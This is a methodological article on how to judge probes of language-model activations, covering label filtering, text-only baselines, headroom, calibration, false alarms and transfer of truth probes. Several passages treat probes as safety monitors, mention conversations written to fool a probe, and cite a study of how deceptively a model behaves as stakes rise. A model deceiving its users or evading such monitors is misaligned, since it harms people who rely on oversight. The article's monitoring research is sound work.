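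In one removed message, written for a high-stakes situation, the writer argues that admitting an error protects integrity better than a hollow achievement would. Another, written for a low-stakes situation, describes journalists carefully checking claims about an organic farming project. Both are hard to classify as high or low stakes without knowing what could go wrong.

The instructions didn't define "high-stakes" and told GPT-4o to rely on its prior knowledge, so the labels reflect GPT-4o's idea of high stakes, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. The confidence score doesn't help with this problem, because a model can be confident in an idea that its users don't share.

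They filtered their six evaluation datasets in much the same way, although the paper gives the minimum confidence for these as 8 in one place and 6 in another. Unlike filtering training data, filtering test data probably makes a probe look better than it would be in practice, because a monitor in real use also has to handle messages that GPT-4o would score 5 or 6.

### What a consistency filter removes

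Suppose a generator writes 1,000 conversations, and a researcher removes every one on which the annotator disagrees with the label. In 600 of them the user states the attribute openly, and the annotator agrees with 99% of the labels. In the other 400 the user only hints at it, and the annotator agrees with 70%. The annotator agrees with 87.4% of the labels overall, about the same as Chen and colleagues' figure for age, but the filter removes 120 of the conversations with hints and only 6 of the others.

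Suppose also that 80 of the 400 hinting conversations don't fit their labels, and that the annotator agrees with the label for 30% of those 80 and for 80% of the 320 that do fit.

| | Written | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute stated openly | 600 | 594 | 6 |
| Only hinted at, label fits | 320 | 256 | 64 |
| Only hinted at, label does not fit | 80 | 24 | 56 |
| Total | 1,000 | 874 | 126 |

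The filter reduces the share of examples whose labels don't fit from 8% to 2.7%. It removes 56 of these examples, but it also removes 64 correctly labeled ones that only hint at the attribute, and the share of such hinting conversations falls from 40% to 32%.

The 64 good examples are the ones the annotator found hardest, because the clues were faint or the user was unusual, so they are not a random sample either. If a 70-year-old asks about a new video game, an annotator may well guess "adolescent", and the filter would then delete one of the few examples that could teach a probe not to rely on the topic.

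The remaining conversations are easier to classify from their words alone. Suppose a classifier that only counts words correctly classifies 98% of the open conversations and 65% of the hinting ones. Its accuracy rises from 84.8% to 87.4% just because open conversations now make up a larger share of the dataset. The real increase would probably be larger, since the filter removes the hinting conversations that are hardest to read.

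A person could check the conversations where there is disagreement and keep the good ones. This would require reading only 126 conversations instead of 1,000.

### Filtering by words

A word filter has the opposite effect. The researcher trains a bag-of-words classifier, which uses word counts but not word order, and removes the examples that are easiest for it to classify. In the made-up case, if the filter removes the easiest fifth of the 874 conversations and all 175 of these state the attribute openly, 419 open conversations and 280 hinting ones remain, so the hinting share is back to 40%. But the 64 good examples that the first filter deleted are still missing.

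McKenzie and colleagues used a bag-of-words classifier to find the words that best predicted the label, then removed the messages that contained the most of these words. The words included "safety", "crisis", "crucial" and "emergency" for high stakes, and "minor", "simple", "delightful" and "whiskers" for low stakes. They report that the classifier was 88.9% accurate on their training data, but don't make clear whether they measured this before or after removing those messages.

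The filter did not stop their probe from relying on these words. In one test message, someone had used the emergency exit to fetch a food delivery and wondered whether that was very wrong. The probe classified the message as high-stakes, but changed to low-stakes when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" also sometimes led the probe to misclassify high-stakes situations.

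Checkervarty measured the effect of a word filter on conversations that language models had written to fool a probe. The experiment compared probes trained with and without the filter on 43 datasets, 1,080 probes in total. The filter changed the average AUROC by −0.0001, with an uncertainty of 0.0024. Balancing the mix of conversation formats made no clear difference either (+0.0021, uncertainty 0.0028), and no property of a dataset predicted whether filtering would help.

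A word filter may have had little to fix in these datasets. Each conversation that the probe misclassified was paired with a copy edited as little as possible to reverse its label, so most words already appeared equally often in both classes. Conversations like those of Chen and colleagues have no such copies and probably contain many more words that give away the label. A filter might help more there, but nobody seems to have tried it.

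A filter should not remove every clue to the correct label. A user who mentions their grandchildren has given real evidence of their age, and a dataset without such clues would be less like real conversations. A researcher can reasonably aim to keep enough examples in which the obvious words are absent or suggest the wrong label.

Ying and colleagues looked for hidden correlations in the activations instead of the words. For each of several datasets, they plotted the activations along the few directions in which they vary most, a method called principal component analysis. True and false statements were thoroughly mixed in these plots, which suggests that they don't differ in a large, irrelevant way, such as length or style. But a smaller difference, such as an extra "not" in many of the false statements, could lie along one of the thousands of directions that the plots leave out. According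 to Ying and colleagues, truth itself lies along these less prominent directions, so the check can't show that a probe would find only truth there.

### When two judges agree

Checkervarty applied the strictest label checks to test data. For instruction following, a pair of test conversations stayed in the dataset only if GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both agreed with the intended label of each reply. For harmful replies, two separate passes by a language model had to agree. Checkervarty then checked 30–40% of the conversations for these two concepts by hand, roughly 600 to 800.

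The generated training conversations seem to have kept the labels specified in their prompts, without further checks. Focusing the checks on the test data is sensible, because a few wrong training labels shift a probe's weights only slightly, while wrong test labels cause correct predictions to be scored as errors.

How much a second judge helps depends on whether the two judges make the same mistakes. Suppose there are only two possible labels and each judge mislabels 10% of the examples. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of the examples and both are wrong on 1%. Keeping only the examples on which they agree leaves 82% of the data, with 1.2% of it mislabeled. If they always mislabel the same examples, they never disagree, so filtering removes nothing and 10% of the labels are still wrong.

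Something like the second case happened in one of Checkervarty's test sets for harmful replies. Claude Opus 5 later reviewed contested examples and rejected about a sixth of those from this set. Most of the rejected examples had a label that fitted the user's request but not the chatbot's reply. For example, a harmless answer to an alarming question might be labelled "harmful". Both passes had made the same mistake, so comparing them could not reveal it.

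The other three test sets for harmful replies are less likely to contain this mistake because they are made of pairs. The two conversations in a pair share a request, so a judge who looked only at the request would give them the same label, and Checkervarty kept a pair only if its labels were opposite. In the faulty set, the harmful and harmless replies answer different requests, so this rule could not catch the error.

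Score filters have the same weakness. In the same review, Claude Opus 5 rejected about a fifth of the contested examples in a set of requests to software tools. GPT-4o had labelled the set, and every label had passed McKenzie and colleagues' score and confidence filter.

### Checking labels by hand

McKenzie and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's labels with their own judgments. They took 20 examples from each of their six evaluation datasets, and two team members scored each example from 1 to 10. The table shows how often two scores fell on the same side of the line between low and high stakes.

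| Dataset | Two people | A person and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 85% | 93% |
| Posts about mental health | 85% | 92% |
| Chatbot conversations | 80% | 89% |
| Requests to software tools | 79% | 87% |
| Doctor-patient conversations | 78% | 84% |
| Prompts meant to elicit harmful replies | 58% | 75% |
| Overall | 78% | 87% |

People agreed with GPT-4o more often than with each other. We should expect this if GPT-4o's labels are nearly always right and people make independent mistakes. If each person is wrong 13% of the time, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.87² + 0.13² = 77% of cases, almost exactly the rate observed between people.

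The calculation assumes that people and GPT-4o don't make the same mistakes, which the check can't test. The check also covers only examples that GPT-4o had found clear, because the researchers had already removed the rest. With so few examples, the margins of error are wide, at about 9 percentage points for the overall agreement with GPT-4o and 21 for the agreement between two people on the last dataset. That dataset contains many examples that require knowledge of a particular culture, and two people agreed on them little more often than if they had flipped coins.

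To further support the labels, McKenzie and colleagues compared GPT-4o's stakes scores with how deceptively a model behaved in five existing datasets. Deception clearly increased with the stakes in two datasets, showed no clear relation in two, and decreased in one. Even a strong relation would have been little evidence of whether the labels are correct, because high stakes and deception are different things.

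The examples they checked by hand are not their generated training messages. For those, the labels rest on GPT-4o alone.

The size of a hand check limits how low an error rate it can establish. If a person finds no errors in n randomly chosen labels, the true error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Checkervarty had a language model sort the generated training conversations by kind, such as unjustified refusals or answers to an outdated question, then checked 180 of them by hand and found no sorting errors. If those 180 were a random sample, fewer than about 1.7% of all the conversations are missorted, at the same confidence level. If the check had covered only 20 conversations, the error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

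### Balance, variety and duplicates

Filters rarely remove the same share of every class. If an annotator agrees with the label on 95% of the "child" conversations but only 75% of the "adolescent" ones, filtering 1,000 of each leaves 950 and 750. A probe trained on the result will lean slightly towards "child" when the evidence is weak. Researchers therefore balance the classes after filtering. McKenzie and colleagues did this for their evaluation datasets by drawing equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples from those that remained.

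A dataset with equal numbers of good and bad replies can still be imbalanced within one kind of conversation. Checkervarty's generated datasets for instruction following have 300 conversations in which the reply follows the instruction and 300 in which it does not. But when the language model sorted them by kind, it found only one to eight good replies of the kind where the chatbot might embellish a text. Almost every conversation of that kind was labelled bad, so a probe could learn to associate requests about such texts with bad replies. Counting the labels within each kind reveals this problem.

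The same kind of count gives a first idea of diversity. McKenzie and colleagues' training data include 903 messages from situations with everyday consumers, but only 36 from situations with blue-collar workers. A probe could fail on all the blue-collar messages without much effect on its average score. Counts by topic or type of person are only a rough guide, though, because 300 messages about the environment could all describe a polluted river.

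Duplicates make the training data less diverse. They do more harm when one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test data, because the probe can then succeed by memorizing. Checkervarty searched every generated dataset for exact and near copies of the test conversations and found none. The conversations used to decide when to stop training also share no opening message with the test conversations, so no pair is split between the two sets.

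### Stereotypes that the generator and annotator share

Suppose a generator makes most of its older adults ask about retirement, and the annotator treats these questions as a sign of an older adult. Consistency would be close to 100%, both models would be confident, and a second judge and many people would agree with them. But a 35-year-old may also ask about retirement, and most questions from people over 64 are about something else.

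*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* shows that probes trained on Chen and colleagues' conversations respond to such cues. Although neither message states an age, "I like dinosaurs and eating candy" consistently led the probes to predict a child, and "Suggest fun things to do during retirement" led probes in later layers to predict an older adult. The author removed words from the messages and found that the nouns were responsible for these predictions.

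A word filter could remove the conversations that mention retirement, but the older adults in the remaining conversations would still ask about their gardens and grandchildren. Using an annotator from another company may not help either, because models from different companies have learned from much of the same text and are likely to share many stereotypes. GPT-3.5 wrote the conversations used to train these probes. Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote new ones for another experiment, and in the published examples, children ask about dinosaurs and a teddy bear who might be a pirate, while an adult wants a memo about third-quarter deadlines.

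To find out how misleading a cue about age is, a researcher needs conversations with people who have reported their age, such as those in PRISM. For questions about retirement, the researcher would count how many of the people who ask them are over 64, and how many of the people over 64 ever ask one.

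## What a probe's accuracy shows

Chen and colleagues present their probes' accuracy as evidence that Llama-2-Chat has an internal model of its user. Their best probes matched the labels of 94% to 98% of held-out conversations, depending on the attribute, but at least two other explanations fit these figures. The probe itself may have learned to infer the attribute, using the activations only as a record of the words in the conversation. Or the words may make the attribute so obvious that any classifier would succeed, even without a language model. Researchers test the first explanation by training probes on random labels, and the second by training a classifier on the text alone.

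### Random labels and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies probes that read activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, and assign each word one of 45 grammatical tags, such as "plural noun". Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary is given a random tag that stays the same at every occurrence. For example, "pizza" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because these tags are random, ELMo could not have learned them during its own training. A probe can learn them only by identifying the word from its activation and memorizing its tag.

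selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained version of the network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

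The linear probe and the large neural network are equally accurate on the real tags. But the network can also learn nearly all the random ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The network also mistakenly tagged company names like "Environmental Systems Co." as plural more often than the linear probe did. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate cues for proper nouns and plural endings into a distinction of its own.

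These results favor linear probes, which Chen and colleagues used. But a linear probe still learned 71.2% of the random tags, so using one doesn't rule out the first explanation.

Other researchers have criticized control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but has only one tag in the control task. A probe does best on the control task by simply memorizing each word's tag, so the control isn't much like the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity seems to give the wrong answer. Its new probe, which prompts the language model, learned 74.5% of the random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. *Information-Theoretic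 Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. It takes more bits when a probe makes errors or needs to be complicated, so a probe that succeeds by memorizing gets a poor result.

It is less clear how to design a control task for whole statements or conversations, which don't recur as words do. The simplest option is to shuffle the labels. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) did this for a probe that recognizes ten emotions, and accuracy on held-out examples fell to 10.6%, about the same as guessing. But any probe, however powerful, would do no better, because a random label on one example doesn't help predict the label on another. Shuffling can reveal a mistake in the experiment, but it can't measure how much of the task the probe learned by itself.

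A useful control needs random labels that depend on a feature the probe might exploit. For example, the probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other, so they were detecting more than position.

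For user attributes, a researcher could assign each topic a random age group, for example by labeling every conversation about homework "older adult". If a probe learned these labels as easily as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones would mean little. But even a perfect result on this test would not rule out the second explanation. A gender probe that responds only to the phrase "my husband" would fail on random topic labels and so look very selective, even though searching the text for that phrase would be just as accurate.

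### What the words alone give away

The text floor is the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses only surface features of the text. This classifier is often a logistic regression fitted to counts of the words and short character strings in each example, with rarer ones given more weight. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it is more accurate than both this kind of classifier and always guessing the most common label.

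An impressive probe accuracy can look modest when compared with simple baselines. The emotion probe in *From Encoding to Generation* was 63.6% accurate, more than six times the rate expected from guessing. But a classifier using word counts reached 54.6%, and a probe on the token embeddings, before the model's first layer, reached 54.5%. The model's layers therefore added about nine percentage points.

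Classifiers that see only the text score lower when the obvious words are misleading, which makes it easier to see what the model contributes to a probe's accuracy. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict what capabilities a request calls for, using 220 requests with misleading surface cues. The probes were right 79% of the time and three text classifiers about 62%. In McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data, word counts predict the labels of the synthetic messages well, but a word-count classifier trained on those messages did far worse than their probe on their six evaluation datasets.

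A direction unrelated to the property can score well. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines difference-of-means probes for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. In the usual test set, the positive examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the negative ones are real user requests, so even someone who knows nothing about testing could tell the two classes apart. Directions with no information about testing reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

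These scores also depend heavily on the prompts used to build the direction. Noël wrote 36 pairs of prompts, each contrasting a test with ordinary use, and applied them to four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The score rose with model size for one pair (a correlation of 0.94) and fell for another (−0.82). Differences between the models explained only 0.8% of the variation in scores, so comparing models by a probe's score is risky unless the researcher has tried many prompts.

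### Floor, ceiling and headroom

How far above the floor a probe should be depends on how much room there is. Garg proposes measuring this room, which he calls the headroom. The floor is the score that a simple description of the input allows, using the same training examples as the probe. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could achieve with everything the model received. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and a probe's normalized score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

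U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 for a probe that matches the floor, 1 for one that reaches the ceiling, and negative for one that does worse than the simple classifier.

Marks and Tegmark trained truth probes on number comparisons and tested them on Spanish translations, where they were 97% accurate. Garg trained a text classifier on the same comparisons. It was right about 49% of the translations, because the wording of "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" is no help in deciding what "silla" means. With a ceiling of 1, the normalized score is

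U = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

The probe recovers nearly all the headroom, so the words in its training data can't explain its success.

Chen and colleagues' gender probe was 94% accurate, which looks almost as good. But a text classifier trained on the same conversations reaches 92%:

U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25

Garg gets 0.27 because he calculates U before rounding the floor. Neither number is precise, because the floor's 95% interval runs from 0.89 to 0.94, and U would be 0.45 at the lower end and 0 at the upper end. When the floor is this high, it is better to say that the probe and the text classifier are about equally accurate than to interpret U.

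These values of U are approximate. Garg can't measure the ceiling for these probes, so he sets it to 1, which can only make a positive U smaller. A better text classifier might raise the floor and lower U.

The ceiling matters most when the data change. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies and probed them for a quantity that depends partly on how much the studies' true effects differ. A new kind of data contained less information about these differences, so the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's score also fell, from 0.64 to 0.40, but U rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82. Judged by the score alone, the model would seem to have become worse at the task.

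A similar problem could arise with user attributes such as age. If a conversation contains no clue to the user's age, the ceiling is close to chance. If the user states their age, the floor is close to 1. Either way, there is almost no headroom, so a probe's accuracy can't show whether the model infers anything about its user. The most informative conversations are those in which a good reader could work out the user's age but a method that only counts words could not.

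### Four published probes compared with their floors

Garg calculated floors for four well-known sets of probes. The scores for places are R², the share of the variation in the places' coordinates that the probe predicts. The other scores are accuracies.

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places around the world | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
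| Othello squares as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes predict a place's location from Llama-2-70B's activations over its name. For places worldwide, they do much better than predictions from spelling alone, though spelling is surprisingly informative. Within New York City they do hardly better than spelling, since many names there contain a borough or a number.

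In Othello, players place discs and flip their opponent's. Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves and probed it for the state of each square. Garg's floor, which uses who placed each disc but ignores all the flips, still beats a linear probe trained to label discs black or white. When Nanda and colleagues instead labeled discs "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player whose turn it was, a linear probe could recover almost the whole board. The model is the same in both cases, so a low U can mean that the researcher chose the wrong labels.

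Truth probes also need a baseline for each dataset. A text classifier trained and tested on the same dataset does no better than guessing on statements about cities, but it is 97% to 99% accurate on number comparisons, where the wording can give away the answer. For example, the smallest number in the dataset is fifty-one, so every statement that ends in "larger than fifty-one" is true. A probe's score of 99% on these comparisons is therefore almost no evidence that a model represents truth, while the same score on cities would be much stronger evidence.

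The user-attribute probes have the highest floors. The last column gives the accuracy of a text classifier trained on the conversations that GPT-3.5 wrote and tested on those that Llama-2-Chat wrote.

| Attribute | Guessing | Floor (95% interval) | Probe | Probe without the added sentence | Floor across generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
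| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The probes that use the added sentence ("I think the age of this user is") all have accuracies within the floor's interval, and the others all fall below the floor. The floor is about the same when the classifier sees only the user's messages, so the clues are in what the fictional users write, not in the chatbot's replies.

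Garg concludes from the last column that the classifiers rely partly on the generator's style. This seems right for age and socioeconomic status, where classifiers trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reach 0.93 and 0.97. For gender, they reach only 0.77, almost the same as when they are trained on the other generator's conversations. Llama-2-Chat's conversations contain weaker clues about gender, perhaps because it was instructed to be "socially unbiased".

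Those conversations would therefore be a better test than the full dataset. If a gender probe were 94% accurate on them, U would be (0.94 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) = 0.74, and the words alone would no longer explain the probe's accuracy well. Chen and colleagues' published accuracies combine conversations from both generators.

Garg concludes that these accuracies "can neither establish nor rule out" that the model represents its user's attributes. A probe that scores at the floor isn't evidence that the model lacks a representation, because the model reads the same words as the text classifier and may well infer the user's age from them. But we would expect the same accuracy if the model's activations only recorded that the user had mentioned homework.

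### Why accuracy rises with depth

Chen and colleagues anticipate the objection that their probes might only be picking up the text. They reply that accuracy generally increases from the early layers to the later ones, which suggests that the model is computing something.

But accuracy would rise with depth even if the model only copied words. The probe reads the activation at "is", the last word of a sentence that is the same in every conversation. Before the first layer, this activation is identical whether the user is a child or a retired teacher, so no probe can do better than guessing. Attention then brings in information from the conversation, layer by layer. Even if it brought in only the fact that the user had mentioned "grandchildren", a probe for "older adult" would become more accurate.

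Hewitt and Liang's experiment gives another reason for caution. Accuracy fell slightly from ELMo's first layer to its second while selectivity rose, perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer. Changes in accuracy between layers can therefore partly reflect how easily a probe can identify the words. Accuracy that rose above the text floor in later layers would be stronger evidence, but the floor for age is 0.98, which leaves almost no room for a rise.

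Chen and colleagues also compared their probes with the model's own answers. When they asked the model directly, it refused to guess the user's gender in 88% of conversations. When they listed the options and started its reply with "I think the gender of this user is", it was right 86% of the time. The same method was 77% accurate for socioeconomic status, 60% for age and 45% for education, all well below the probes. The gap could mean that the model has information about the user that its answers leave out, or that the probes learned to interpret clues that the model doesn't use. The second explanation is plausible because a text classifier beats the model's answers by similar margins.

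### Calibration

Anyone who uses a probe to monitor conversations or to show people what a chatbot has assumed about them needs to know what its scores mean. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that shows the probe's score as a percentage next to each attribute. A probe is calibrated if these percentages match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the users it rates 80% likely to be women should be women.

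McKenzie and colleagues checked the calibration of their high-stakes probes on six datasets, using GPT-4o's ratings as the standard. The probes mostly underestimated the stakes. They did especially badly on posts about mental health and on doctor-patient conversations, although the doctor-patient dataset has only 86 test examples. A researcher can correct a consistent bias by rescaling the scores.

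Calibration can also fail when the mix of users changes. Suppose a probe for "child" is perfectly calibrated on Chen and colleagues' data, where a quarter of the users are children, and gives a user a score of 0.9. The odds that this user is a child are 9 to 1. Without the conversation, they would be 1 to 3, so the conversation has multiplied them by 27.

Suppose the same conversation takes place on a service where 2% of users are children. The odds that the user is a child start at 1 to 49, and the conversation raises them to 27 to 49, a probability of 36%. The dashboard would still show 90%. Synthetic datasets usually have groups of equal size, so reading a probe's score as a probability requires adjusting it for the groups' real proportions.

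### False alarms when the positive cases are rare

AUROC is also the average share of positive examples that a probe catches across all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. Most of that range is useless for a monitor that alerts a person every time it flags something. Researchers therefore also report the share caught at a fixed low false-alarm rate, usually 1%, where the probe flags one in a hundred harmless examples.

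McKenzie and colleagues' probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, but the best one caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best of the language models used as monitors caught 55%. Half of the examples in the test data were high-stakes. The table compares one million conversations with that mix to one million in which only one in 1,000 is high-stakes.

| | Half are high-stakes | One in 1,000 is high-stakes |
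|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Caught by the probe | 215,000 | 430 |
| Missed | 285,000 | 570 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 9,990 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 98% | 4% |

The probe is equally good at its task in both columns. In the second column, it raises 9,990 false alarms on 999,000 harmless conversations, about 23 for every real case it catches. The best language model would do only slightly better, catching 550 real cases with the same number of false alarms.

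For this reason, McKenzie and colleagues suggest using the probe as a filter that takes little compute and selects conversations for a larger model to check, rather than acting on its alarms directly. If the larger model correctly flagged 55% of the high-stakes conversations the probe selected and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, about 237 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain. This calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated errors, which is optimistic because both may misclassify the same conversations. The probe would also have missed 570 high-stakes conversations, which the larger model would never check.

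A higher rate of false alarms is acceptable in a filter. McKenzie and colleagues suggest 20% to 40%, where their probes catch a much larger share of the conversations they are meant to detect. The larger model would then have to check at least 200,000 of the million conversations. This still takes less compute than checking them all, but the reduction is much smaller than the probe's low compute use might suggest.

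Much lower false-alarm rates are hard even to measure. For at least half of the alarms in the second column to be correct, the probe could raise no more than 430 false alarms while catching its 430 cases, a false-alarm rate of about 0.04%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is this low, a researcher would need about 7,000 harmless test examples with no false alarms, but the six test datasets contain only about 3,200 in total.

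### Checks against real people

Chen and colleagues also tested their gender probe on 3,044 real Reddit users whose gender was known from the short labels they attach to their usernames. They put five comments by each user into a message to the chatbot. Without further training, the probe with the added sentence had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5. This is better evidence than the 0.94 on synthetic conversations, because the comments didn't come from a generator instructed to reveal the user's gender. A text floor would still help, since some of the comments may mention a wife or a boyfriend.

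The probe without the added sentence scored only 0.70, though the two probes had differed by just three percentage points on synthetic conversations. Chen and colleagues suggest that the probe without the sentence did worse because its training data had no requests like these. Alternatively, the model may infer a person's gender from their comments mainly when a sentence prompts it to.

Nineteen people then tried the probes in live conversations, using a dashboard that showed the probes' readings while they asked the chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. After six turns, the readings matched the participants' own accounts of their age, gender and education 78% of the time, averaged over the three attributes.

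This figure is hard to interpret because the participants were so similar. All 19 had a college degree, and apparently all were in the "adult" group (ages 18 to 64). Eleven were women. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, female, college" would have been right about 49 of the 57 attributes, or 86%. The probes were trained without information about who would take part, so this doesn't make them useless. But a group that included children, retired people and people who left school early would have been a much better test.

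Over all turns, the probe's accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. Of the six women whose conversations went beyond four turns, the probe misclassified three as men. One had asked for camping ideas, another had mentioned that she enjoyed outdoor activities, and the third had told the chatbot, "I don't own any dresses." The dashboard also gave the first and third the lowest level of education. Chen and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to establish a difference in accuracy between men and women. Still, the mistakes fit the stereotypes that the training conversations probably contain.

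The dashboard classified one man as female, although he had not mentioned his gender, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The probe had apparently read the chatbot's assumption correctly, though the assumption was wrong. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that there is no external ground truth for a model's belief about its user, because what matters is who the model takes the user to be. The dashboard study's accuracy figures count this man's classification as an error, even though the dashboard was meant to show such assumptions.

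## Whether a probe works on new material

Transfer is how well a probe performs on a different kind of data from its training data. It is a harder test than accuracy on held-out examples, because held-out examples come from the same source as the training data and contain the same shortcuts, such as older adults all asking about retirement. Chen and colleagues' gender probe, for example, did worse on Reddit comments than on held-out synthetic conversations.

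A probe can do worse than guessing on new data. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the probe detects something that correlates with one label in the training data and the opposite label in the new data.

### From numbers to translations

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one or two of their datasets of true and false statements and tested them on all the others. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements translating Spanish words into English, with each of three fitting methods. Probes transferred less well in the smallest model, LLaMA-2-7B. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract properties, possibly including truth. Larger models also know more facts, but that alone doesn't explain why a direction found on one topic works better on another.

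Marks and Tegmark centered the data by subtracting the average activation, and these accuracies depend on that step. Centering puts the cutoff between true and false in a sensible place when about half the statements are true. A monitor that receives one sentence at a time would have to use an average from other data, so it might be less accurate.

Adding negated statements about cities to the affirmative ones in the training data improved the probes' average accuracy on the other datasets. Most of the improvement was on negated translations, so the probes had mainly learned to handle the word "not". But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, even though most of the test statements look nothing like number comparisons. Training on statements and their opposites seems to cancel out properties other than truth, as in the earlier made-up example.

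That example, with one number for truth and one for association, can also show how the two properties interact. Suppose the model writes truth with strength s and association with strength r. The direction from false to true is then (s, r) for affirmative statements and (s, −r) for negated ones. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, is

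cosine = (s² − r²)/(s² + r²)

The two directions are almost opposite if association is much stronger than truth, perpendicular if association and truth are equally strong, and almost the same if truth is much stronger. Marks and Tegmark saw this sequence from the early to the later layers of LLaMA-2-13B.

Whether a probe appears to work on new material can depend on the layer it is trained on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 on, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. But at layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

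### One truth direction or many

Some researchers hold that a model has a general truth direction, and that probes fail to find it because their training data are too narrow. If a probe trained on statements about numbers can classify Spanish translations, the model presumably represents something that true statements on both topics share. On this view, a probe fails on negated statements only because its training data had too few of them. Liu and colleagues found that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of accuracy on other datasets, but training on more than 40 datasets made them robust.

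Others argue that models have several distinct notions of truth. A single property shared by a correct sum, a correct translation and an honest answer may not help a model predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann's results on negation support this view. Ying and colleagues also cite Azizian and colleagues, who found that truth directions for different tasks are nearly perpendicular. On this view, probes transfer between simple factual datasets because those datasets are alike, not because the model has a general notion of truth.

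*Truth is Universal* had proposed that truth occupies two dimensions, with one direction that works for all statements and one that reverses when a statement is negated. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 12, which *Truth is Universal* had analyzed, each direction explained about a third of the truth-related variation. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained 38% and the general one about 10%, while in the middle layers the general direction explained more than the reversing one. The two-dimensional account may therefore describe only one stage of the model's processing.

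A probe trained on easy statements can also perform poorly on harder ones. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities, which require little counting, had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82 on held-out examples, so the activations contained relevant information that the first probe did not detect.

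Their results on arithmetic are weaker evidence for separate kinds of truth. Probes trained on equations with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on equations with three, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. The model may not have worked out whether such an equation is correct by the time it reaches the full stop, in which case even a perfect truth probe should fail. Poulis and colleagues did not test the model's own answers.

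Asking the model to evaluate a statement can change how well a probe works on new material. When Poulis and colleagues put a question such as "Is the following correct?" before each statement, probes trained on two-operation arithmetic reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual statements. Without a question, they transferred poorly. But probes trained without a question often did much worse when tested with one, so a developer needs to train and use a probe with similar prompts.

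### Results for five kinds of truth

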